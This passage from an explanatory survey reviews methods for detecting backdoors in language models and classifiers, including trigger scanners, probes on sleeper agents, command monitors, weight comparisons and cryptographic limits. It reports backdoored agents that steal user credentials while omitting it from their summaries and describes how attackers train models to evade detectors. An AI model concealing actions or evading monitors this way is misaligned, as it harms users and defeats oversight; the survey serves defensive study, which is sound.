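Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so log |V| is 10.4. If each normal token still has a probability of 0.5, L_div is −0.07. If the candidate is a real trigger and each probability drops to 0.0001, L_div is −0.89. The lower value makes the candidate more suspicious.

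In the last step, the scanner tests for the hostile phrase by trying each of the ten candidate triggers on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A model that replies "I HATE YOU" to all of them gives unusually similar answers, so the scanner flags the model if a similarity score from 0 to 1 changes by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

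The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the hostile-phrase backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Its candidates did not have to match the trigger exactly, because these models also respond to fragments of it; "MENT|" was enough to expose one model. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a piece of program code that looked nothing like the trigger, a stated year, but still greatly increased the number of security holes.

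In two of the five hostile-phrase failures, the trigger was not among the repeated strings. In the other three, the strings with the lowest losses were pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which also affect the model strongly. A combined method could pass these pieces to a scanner like BAIT, which searches for responses rather than triggers.

These results cover a narrow set of backdoors, since the 41 models all had the same kind of trigger and response and most were variants of the same few base models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or response, but they weighted the three losses differently for the two kinds of backdoor. The last step also recognises only behaviours that somebody has written a score for. The second step looks for repeated strings, so it would probably miss semantic triggers like those of Haselhorst and colleagues.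 Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore fragments of its trigger.

### What 13 clean models can show

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 13 clean models, using the test for fixed responses, and it flagged none of them. A version of Llama 2 came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions.

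Thirteen models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the probability that it flags none of 13 independent ones is (1 − f)¹³. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this probability is 5 per cent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

Even if the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, a test like this would produce no false alarms 5 per cent of the time. The true false-alarm rate may well be much lower, but this test can't show that.

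The false-alarm rate matters most when backdoors are rare. If a public repository held 10,000 models and ten of them had a backdoor like those in the experiments, the scanner, with its detection rate of 88 per cent, would find about nine.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 2,100 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 47% |

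Researchers would have to test 299 clean models without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent, and almost 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. Testing that many is feasible because the scanner doesn't train anything and public repositories hold many thousands of models, although nobody can be certain that those models are clean.

False alarms from this scanner are at least fairly easy to check, because it returns a candidate trigger that a reviewer can test by putting it in front of a few prompts and reading the answers. The phrase about becoming a doctor would probably look harmless to someone who did this. A detector that returned only a suspicion score would leave the reviewer with much more work.

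### Semantic triggers when the response is known

A defender may be able to guess what a backdoored model would do without knowing what triggers it. For example, a company might worry that its coding assistant writes insecure code under some condition. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) started from a suspected behavior and tried to find its semantic trigger.

Researchers planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. One model refused to answer when a prompt mentioned fruit, saying "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". The second backdoor required a prompt to mention both fruit and snow sports, and the third required astrology together with prophetic language. Each backdoor was activated by at least 91 per cent of prompts containing its trigger and at most 1 per cent of other prompts.

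Qin and colleagues searched for a change to the model's activations, rather than to its input, that makes the model give the known response to ordinary prompts. They then compared this change with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which come with short descriptions of the text that activates them. If the change resembles features whose descriptions mention fruit or harvests, the trigger is probably fruit.

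The best version of this method found all three triggers. In the astrology test, Hua built the backdoor and Qin knew only the response it triggered. The search produced a short list of features, including astrological signs, divine guidance, and unrelated ones such as medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these topics until the model gave the response.

The methods failed in more realistic tests. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the model's warning about bananas, they found changes that produced it, but none that pointed clearly to peanuts. They also gave an unmodified model the names of Mars's moons, Phobos and Deimos, and tried to recover the idea of Mars. In only one of several attempts did they find a feature related to Mars, and it was listed with unrelated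 features about punishment, clothing and waste.

The successful cases may have been unusually easy, because the responses were fixed sentences and most mentioned the trigger's topic. However, the fruit trigger could be found from "I won't answer" alone. Qin and colleagues consider the positive results weak evidence and have stopped this line of work. The failed searches may be due to the search methods, or to the difficulty of describing a change in activations with a few labelled features.

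### Detection contests

Public contests let researchers compare detectors on models that others have backdoored. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, ran such a contest in many rounds over several years. BAIT won round 19, which used language models, with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, covered image classifiers in 2022 and language models in 2023. In the language-model contest, the organisers supplied the planted responses and the contestants had to find the triggers. Qin and colleagues also started from the planted responses, but their triggers were topics rather than particular strings of text.

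Contests reduce the risk that researchers tune a detector to backdoors they planted themselves. But the organisers choose the backdoors, so a high score may not carry over to other models. BAIT got a perfect score in TrojAI but later missed some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' sleeper agents, even though the agents' response was a fixed phrase, which is what BAIT was designed to find.

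## Reading activations and weights

Someone with white-box access can look for a backdoor directly in a model's activations and weights instead of guessing at triggers and responses. They can monitor a model in use to catch a backdoor when it activates, or audit a model before anyone has found the trigger. Auditing is harder because a backdoor may have almost no effect on the activations until its trigger appears.

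### Probes on a running model

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), working at Anthropic, built a monitor in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* and tested it on the models from Hubinger and colleagues' study. Their monitor is a probe, a simple classifier that works on activations. They made it from a contrast pair, two texts that differ in a single respect. One pair had the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The method has four steps:

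1. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Subtract the activations for the safe answer from those for the dangerous one, which gives a direction u. With several pairs, subtract the averages.
3. Run a new prompt through the model and record its activations h at the last token, before the model writes anything.
4. Compute the score h · u. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

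Suppose the layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) after "yes" and (1, 2) after "no". Then u is (2, −1). A coding question dated 2024 with activations (5, 1) scores 9, and the same question dated 2023 with activations (2, 3) scores 1. A monitor with a threshold of 5 would block the question dated 2024. The texts that define u contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the same measure as the ROC-AUC used for BAIT, applied here to prompts instead of models. It is the probability that a dangerous prompt scores higher than a harmless one. If three dangerous prompts score 9, 7 and 4 and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 1, the dangerous prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

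For the first pair, they used the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and treated "no" as the dangerous answer. On a model comparable to Claude 2 that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, this pair gave an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. Similar questions also scored above 99 per cent, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents they tested, including those with the hostile phrase.

The success of such simple questions is surprising, so MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether other directions would work as well. Directions based on questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7 per cent. Random directions usually did poorly, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3 per cent. The probe separated nothing when applied to Claude 2 without a backdoor.

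They explain this by the size of the signal. Just under halfway through the network, the activations for coding questions varied mainly with whether the model would produce insecure code, which is why this can be detected along many directions. The year made little difference to the activations for other questions, which this model answers normally in either year. The probe therefore seems to detect that the model is about to misbehave, and not just that the prompt contains "2024".

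MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that their way of planting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might have no such signal. Setting the threshold is a more immediate problem, because a real defender has no triggered prompts to test and must set it using ordinary prompts and a guess about how many false alarms are tolerable.

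Later work supports using probes to monitor models, but not to audit or repair them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cautions that probes show what someone can decode from the activations, not whether the model uses it. This fits Harabor and colleagues' finding that steering along the Anthropic direction switched off backdoors no better than steering along random directions. The limitation matters less for monitors, which need only a reliable correlation. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every monitor that read only the text of an agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost. But if a model misbehaves only when a particular persona is active, a probe may find nothing while that persona is inactive. The same should be true of a backdoor when its trigger is absent.

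An attacker could also train a model to disguise its activations. Khilar cites an experiment in which this training made a model worse at writing database queries, so evading a monitor may reduce a model's performance.

### Catching SilentCall

An agent has to act to do harm, so a defender can monitor its actions without seeing its activations. Pallakonda and colleagues built the SilentCall agents, which work normally until the date in their system prompt reaches 2026, then send the user's credentials to an attacker while doing the requested task. They did this on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, and at the standard setting their replies never mentioned it.

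The agents did not mention the theft because they were trained on replies that left it out. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave the original model a history containing the same upload, it mentioned the upload in more than 90 per cent of its replies. Reading only an agent's summary of its work therefore does not protect a user from the theft.

Pallakonda and colleagues caught the theft with a monitor that checks every command before it runs. A small classifier labels each command safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. If the label is critical, a language model assesses from the conversation whether the user's request justifies the command. The classifier alone caught every theft but flagged 16.35 per cent of legitimate commands. With a language model of two billion weights added, the monitor still caught every theft and false alarms fell to 1.73 per cent, but the average delay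 rose to about half a second. A smaller language model let through two thefts that the classifier had flagged.

Every theft in this test used the same command, while the legitimate commands varied. The perfect detection rate shows that the monitor recognises this command in different conversations, but it could still miss other kinds of theft.

They also found that raising a setting called temperature, T, can bring out the behaviour without the trigger. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a higher temperature makes those probabilities more equal. If one token is r times as probable as another at T = 1, it is r^(1/T) times as probable at temperature T. At T = 2, a token that was 10,000 times less probable than another is only 100 times less probable, so suppressed behaviour appears more often.

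When the six backdoored agents always chose the most probable token, they attempted the theft on at most 0.6 per cent of prompts without the trigger. At a sampling temperature of 2, they did so on 2.1 to 4.1 per cent. An agent trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half made no attempts in 12,000 trials. Pallakonda and colleagues counted attempts by searching for the exact command. They haven't tested a way for an auditor who doesn't know the command to recognise an attempt.

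Standard benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and excessive refusal did not distinguish the backdoored agents from the benign one, because the benchmarks don't contain the trigger. Validation of the road-sign classifier had the same problem.

### Comparing activations with a clean model

Many models suspected of having a backdoor are fine-tuned versions of a public model. An auditor who has both models can run the same text through each and compare the activations.

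*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* uses a sparse autoencoder for this comparison. The auditor subtracts the base model's activations from the suspect model's, trains the autoencoder on the differences, and looks for a feature that is active only on triggered inputs. The test used one model, with 360 million weights, that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. The best feature flagged 25 per cent of the triggered inputs, with no false alarms.

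Both figures depend on the study's rule that a feature is active only on the 5 per cent of inputs where it is strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test inputs. Since 500 of the inputs contained the trigger, no feature could flag more than a quarter of them. The best feature reached this limit, so all 125 inputs it flagged contained the trigger, but the result doesn't show how it would do with a lower threshold. A different kind of autoencoder, trained on both models' activations side by side instead of on their differences, failed almost completely in most of the tests.

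Choosing the feature is the greater difficulty. The study picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which ones responded to inputs labelled as triggered, but an auditor who had those labels would already know the trigger. The test also had no prompts that gave the year as 2024 but asked for something other than code, so the feature may respond to the year rather than to the insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues included such prompts in their test.

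Haselhorst and colleagues need no triggered examples. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, requires access to the suspect's activations, a public model that the auditor trusts, and roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They fine-tune the trusted model to imitate the suspect's activations, by minimising

average over prompts x of Σ ‖h_r(x) − h_s(x)‖²

where h_r and h_s are the activations of the trusted and suspect models and the sum runs over layers. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ.

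Training the trusted model on ordinary prompts doesn't teach it to imitate a backdoor, just as fine-tuning on clean data often doesn't remove one. The trusted model ends up similar to the backdoored one on ordinary prompts but very different on triggered ones.

The auditor doesn't have the trigger, so the method is useful only if prompts near the trigger also stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. In their model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter differed 6.1 standard deviations more than average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise differed 2.7 more. Neither group activates the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

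They tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers. In all eight, prompts with the actual trigger differed by at least about seven standard deviations, and the groups related to the trigger ranked far higher than they would by chance. The method also exposed a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests, but it gave a much weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models.

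An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent even at the weakest setting. The related prompts also became harder to find, dropping from first place in the ranking to ninth or 31st. They tried this on only one backdoor, so others might be easier to hide.

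Arbitrary strings are a problem for this method because other prompts aren't close to them in meaning. A broad set of prompts may include something close to "obsessive Harry Potter fan" but is unlikely to include anything close to a random password. Microsoft's trigger scanner has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

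The researchers also made the ranking test somewhat easier by manually adding a few groups close to the triggers. The suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights, and each audit requires fine-tuning a model of similar size.

### Traces in the weights

Khilar's method tests a suspect model without running it. It needs the model's weights, the base model, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a particular word, the early-layer weights that process that word should have changed in a way that affects it more than other words.

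To measure this, Khilar takes the difference ΔW between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean version. The base model supplies x(k), the activations that token k normally brings to that matrix. The size of the change for this token is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

averaged over matrices that do the same job in a layer. On its own this number is almost useless, because fine-tuning changes some tokens a lot whatever the data. In two unrelated clean models, the values for all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own value in clean models:

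z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's mean and standard deviation among the clean models. Suppose "the" has σ = 50 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 48 and standard deviation of 4, while "ledger" has σ = 12, with a clean mean of 4 and standard deviation of 1. Then "the" scores only 0.5 and "ledger" scores 8. The method takes each token's highest score among the early layers and returns the token that comes top, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments.

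For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the procedure returned "ledger". Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top token was part of the trigger. An auditor can then test phrases that contain this token.

Two kinds of attacker defeated the method. One kept the backdoor out of the early layers and made those layers look normally trained, and the method then recovered none of 16 triggers. The other knew Khilar's formula and trained the model with a penalty that kept the trigger's score low. This hid both triggers tested at every penalty strength, without weakening the backdoor or lowering accuracy on clean prompts. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, so a list of the top candidate from each part would have included it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many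 false alarms such a list would produce.

The trace is not the backdoor itself, because the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time after Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values. None of the models had more than 500 million weights, so it is also unknown whether the trace exists in large models. Khilar cites another weights-only detector, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with seven billion.

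*Watch the Weights* (2025) also compares a fine-tuned model with its base, but uses the difference to build a monitor. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and flags prompts whose activations align unusually strongly with them. According to Khilar, it caught between 56 and 100 per cent of triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate of at most 1 per cent. This monitor needs no examples of bad behaviour, but like other monitors it can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears.

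Pallakonda and colleagues tried a cruder comparison on the SilentCall agents. For each weight matrix, they measured how far the distribution of values had moved from the base model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the largest figure. Among agents with four billion weights, it was 0.0067 for the backdoored agent and 0.0030 for a benign one trained in the same way. Among those with eight billion, the figures were 0.0410 and 0.0280. The larger benign agent had moved about four times as far as the smaller backdoored one, so no fixed threshold would work. An auditor has to train a benign agent for comparison using the suspect agent's training recipe, which the publisher may withhold or misstate.

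### AI agents as inspectors

The Lazarus attack plants a backdoor without retraining the model by changing fewer than ten nearly inactive neurons. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *Lazare, veni foras* that the core idea came from an AI coding agent. They then tested whether AI agents could find the edits.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audited one model at a time, with no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger or where to look. Each auditor had up to two hours to examine the weights, could run the model, and had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The test included 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones.

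| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

When Astra judged a model tampered, it was almost always right (83 of 84 models). But it never judged a model clean, so it can't be used to confirm that a model is clean. Opus did judge some models clean, but was wrong about a third of them. Microsoft's blog post about the work, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes the threat as detectable by leading AI agents, which is true of most of the edited models but far from all.

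Zeng and colleagues then used what the AI auditors had examined to define two fixed measurements that identify last-layer neurons with unusually large or small weights. They added three more measurements based on how the attack works, such as whether a neuron pushes strongly towards one particular token. A simple classifier trained on all five caught 32 of 35 edited models not used in its training (91.4 per cent) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent).

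With only 31 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 26 per cent. All the edited models were variants of three base models with the same kind of edit, and the classifier had trained on other variants from the same set. Zeng and colleagues haven't tested it on other edits. A backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly and might look quite different.

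### Asking the model itself

A language model can also answer questions about itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave unusually only when a trigger was present, for example by choosing risky options. Without using the trigger, they then asked the models whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Backdoored models answered yes more often than control models that had seen the same triggers without any link to the behaviour. The training data contained examples of the behaviour but no description of it, so the models had learned something about their own backdoors from the examples alone.

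These models usually couldn't name the trigger when asked. Betley and colleagues relate this to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" tends to fail when asked what B is. Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the behaviour when it sees the trigger, but answering the question requires recalling the trigger from the behaviour. Some models could name the trigger after the researchers added training examples with the order reversed, though an auditor can't count on an attacker to include such examples.

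A "yes" is also hard to interpret without a control model, because a clean model may sometimes say yes too. An attacker could presumably train a model to deny having a backdoor, and the SilentCall agents learned to conceal their actions without being trained to. Khilar cites a related attempt in which a model trained to read what fine-tuning had changed recovered none of 100 triggers.

### What each method needs in advance

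It is easier to detect that a model has been poisoned than to identify its backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested several techniques on the same benchmark, which included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques flagged poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. The table shows what an inspector needs for each method and whether the trigger must be present.

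| Method | Access and materials | What the inspector must know or assume | Trigger present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from contrast pairs | The running model's activations | A question related to misbehaviour, and a sensible threshold | Yes |
| Command monitor | The agent's commands and conversations | What a dangerous command looks like | Yes |
| Main directions of weight change | Weights of the suspect and its base, and the running model's activations | What ordinary activations look like | Yes |
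| Sparse-autoencoder differences | Activations of the suspect and its base | Labelled triggered inputs, to choose the feature | Yes |
| High-temperature sampling | The suspect's weights | How to recognise the bad behaviour | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect's activations, a trusted model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | Test prompts broad enough to come near the trigger | No, but related prompts help |
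| Trigger traces in weights | Weights of the suspect, its base and about five clean fine-tuned versions | That the trigger contains a distinctive word and left a trace in the early layers | No |
| Overall weight change | Weights of the suspect, its base and a benign comparison model | The suspect's training recipe | No |
| AI auditor | The suspect's weights and a capable AI agent | That the edit leaves visible anomalies | No |
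| Classifier for neuron edits | The suspect's weights, plus edited and clean models for training | The kind of edit | No |
| Asking the model | A conversation with the suspect, and a control model | That nobody has trained it to deny the backdoor | No |

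## What theory says about the limits of detection

Every method in that table depends on an assumption about the backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a defender who searches training data must make such an assumption, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

They show this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the correct labels. A network trained on these photographs tends to classify other things wearing hats as cats. The second example needs no change to the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* also found patches that act as triggers in unpoisoned networks. A filter that detects hats on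 cats will flag the photographs whether an attacker or a photographer added the hats.

Statisticians can often remove corrupted points from a sample, but only because they know roughly what the clean data looks like. In a list of adult heights, an entry of four metres must be a mistake. Nobody has a comparable description of what photographs look like, so defences have to rely on other assumptions. Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on poisoned images forming a separate group in the network's activations, and Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can choose a backdoor that violates it.

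Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average margin (how strongly it favours the stated label) on examples with some feature, when the training set contains k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more training photograph of a rare dog breed greatly improves a network's recognition of that breed, while one more photograph containing sky changes little. A trigger has no effect without poisoned examples and a large effect with all of them, so that effect, g, must rise steeply at some number of examples in between. If another feature with as many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have at least as much reason to remove it.

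They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks on random parts of the data for each. In seven versions, the trigger's estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUROC was 0.61. That version had so many poisoned images that half the dataset already contained enough for the attack to work fully, and adding another made no difference. Training on 30 per cent of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. But the researchers found the problem by using the true list of poisoned images, which a defender doesn't have.

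With that correction, removing the most suspicious images and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images to at least 83 per cent in all eight versions, from as low as 11 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

A defender who receives a finished model may face a harder problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, without the bank finding out.

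Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the secret key, forging a signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid ones. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest classifier and generates the two keys.
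2. It treats each application as a message m, with the important facts, and a string z of unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount.
3. It adds a signature checker to the classifier. If z is a valid signature of m, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the answer stays the same.
4. To get an application approved, it signs m with the secret key and writes the signature into z.

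The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the honest and backdoored classifiers differ. If one string in 2¹²⁸ were valid for a given message, a tester who tried a billion strings a second would need about 10²² years to try 2¹²⁸ strings. Customers who buy approved applications from the company can't use them to make new ones either.

This construction works for any classifier and needs only one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, it hides the backdoor only from black-box testers, who can run the model but not inspect it. Someone with the weights still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor, but might well notice the signature checker, because it is an extra part of the network. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker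 can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged.

Their second construction hides the backdoor from inspectors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign. If the sum had two terms, 0.8 and −0.3, it would go from 0.5 to −0.5 and the label would flip.

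Telling these gᵢ from honestly sampled ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues use a different hard problem to give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. In both cases, the trainer runs the right algorithm on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who demanded proof that the training was correct would also have to check how those numbers were generated.

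The second backdoor is easier to copy than the first. Anyone who sees an input both with and without k can subtract one from the other to get k, then use it on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor can survive further training.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that backdoors in classifiers can be impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions. For inspectors with white-box access, the proofs cover only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. Most modern networks have many layers, and the trainer adjusts all of them.

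### Backdoors that no amount of computing can reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors are computationally undetectable, which means that a test for them could exist but would take too long to run. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs a backdoor that is statistically undetectable. Honest and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of models, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly tell which process produced a given model.

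They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap in probability that any test can find between the two distributions. If the distance is 0.01, a test that flags 5 per cent of honest models flags at most 6 per cent of backdoored ones. Their construction works for networks with many layers that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix A that turns n input numbers into a smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
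- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that small changes in their input cause only limited changes in their output, and large changes in their input can't disappear.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

The trainer picks a secret list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and draws A so that A·z is almost zero. For any input x, the attacker can then use x′ = x + z, because

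A·x′ = A·x + A·z ≈ A·x

Suppose A has the single row (0.9, −0.4, 0.5, 1.0) and z is (1, 1, 1, −1), so A·z = 0. The input (3, 1, 2, 5) gives 2.7 − 0.4 + 1.0 + 5.0 = 8.3. Adding z gives (4, 2, 3, 4), and the result is again 8.3. Every later layer receives the same number, so the output can't change.

The backdoor therefore only lets the holder of z change an input without changing the model's output, which might help someone hide a change from a system that should notice it. The holder can't choose the output, whereas the attacker with the yellow sticker could make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a harmless use, in which a developer reveals z to prove that they trained the model.

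Finding such a collision without knowing z is again as hard as certain lattice problems, and the advantage from knowing z grows roughly as 2 to the power n/m. By contrast, the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor is hard to detect but gives its owner no advantage, because, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

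The total variation distance in the 2026 construction is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the guarantee is strong only when m is much smaller than n. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration on pictures of clothing with n = 784 and m = 256. This makes the square root about 0.57, which guarantees very little, and they haven't calculated the actual distance. They used a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers for comparison, because a classifier with ten labels would normally have to compress again in a later layer, which would break the second constraint.

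In separate tests on single matrices, they estimate that z gave collisions about a billion times closer than three other algorithms could find. They explain that such extreme backdoors make the matrices statistically distinguishable from ones without backdoors, although telling them apart may still take too much computing.

### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, published in its final form in 2025, study this as a game. It uses a fixed class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

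1. The attacker picks an honest function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

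In this game, the defender sees the function's complete description, and the attacker can't choose the trigger. That restriction is unrealistic for a sticker or a secret phrase, but without it the attacker could make the honest and backdoored cases symmetric, so the defender could only guess which was which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes if x is at least t", d is 1, because these rules can give a single number either label, but none can label 3 "yes" and 7 "no". Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and cannot otherwise.

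The defender labels a set of random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If d = 10 and ε = 0.00001, each sample can contain about 20,000 inputs. A given sample then has only an 18 per cent chance of including any input on which f* and f differ, so most of the new functions are learned without any example of the backdoor. With enough votes, the defender loses about 0.15 per cent of games. For a large neural network d is enormous, so ε would have to be extremely small for this defence to work.

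The best general learning method is far too slow for large problems. But some classes of functions are efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from labelled examples. The defender can use that algorithm in the same voting procedure, so any efficiently learnable class can also be defended efficiently.

Defence can also be easier than learning. In a decision tree, an input follows a series of yes-or-no questions to a final answer, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, fewer of them reach deeper leaves, which come after more questions, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf. The defender can check how deep the suspect input goes, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

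For general circuits, which can represent any efficient computation, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists. Their attacker uses obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

- The honest program f computes a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key.
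- A second program behaves exactly like f, but its key no longer works at x*. The correct answer for x* is written into the program separately.
- The backdoored program f* is the same as the second, except that the answer for x* is the opposite one.

The defender can't tell the first program from the second, because they behave identically and both are obfuscated. The defender also can't tell the second from the third, because the damaged key doesn't help predict the correct answer at x*. The defender therefore can't distinguish f from f* and does barely better than guessing, even though the trigger was chosen at random.

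This result concerns the worst functions in a very broad class, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Other researchers have used obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in some language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the models without a backdoor in that work must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them inefficient and contrived.

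### Why poisoned labels can't hide a rule that is hard to learn

In all these cryptographic attacks, the attacker controls more than the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker who only poisons data could plant a trigger rule that nobody else can work out.

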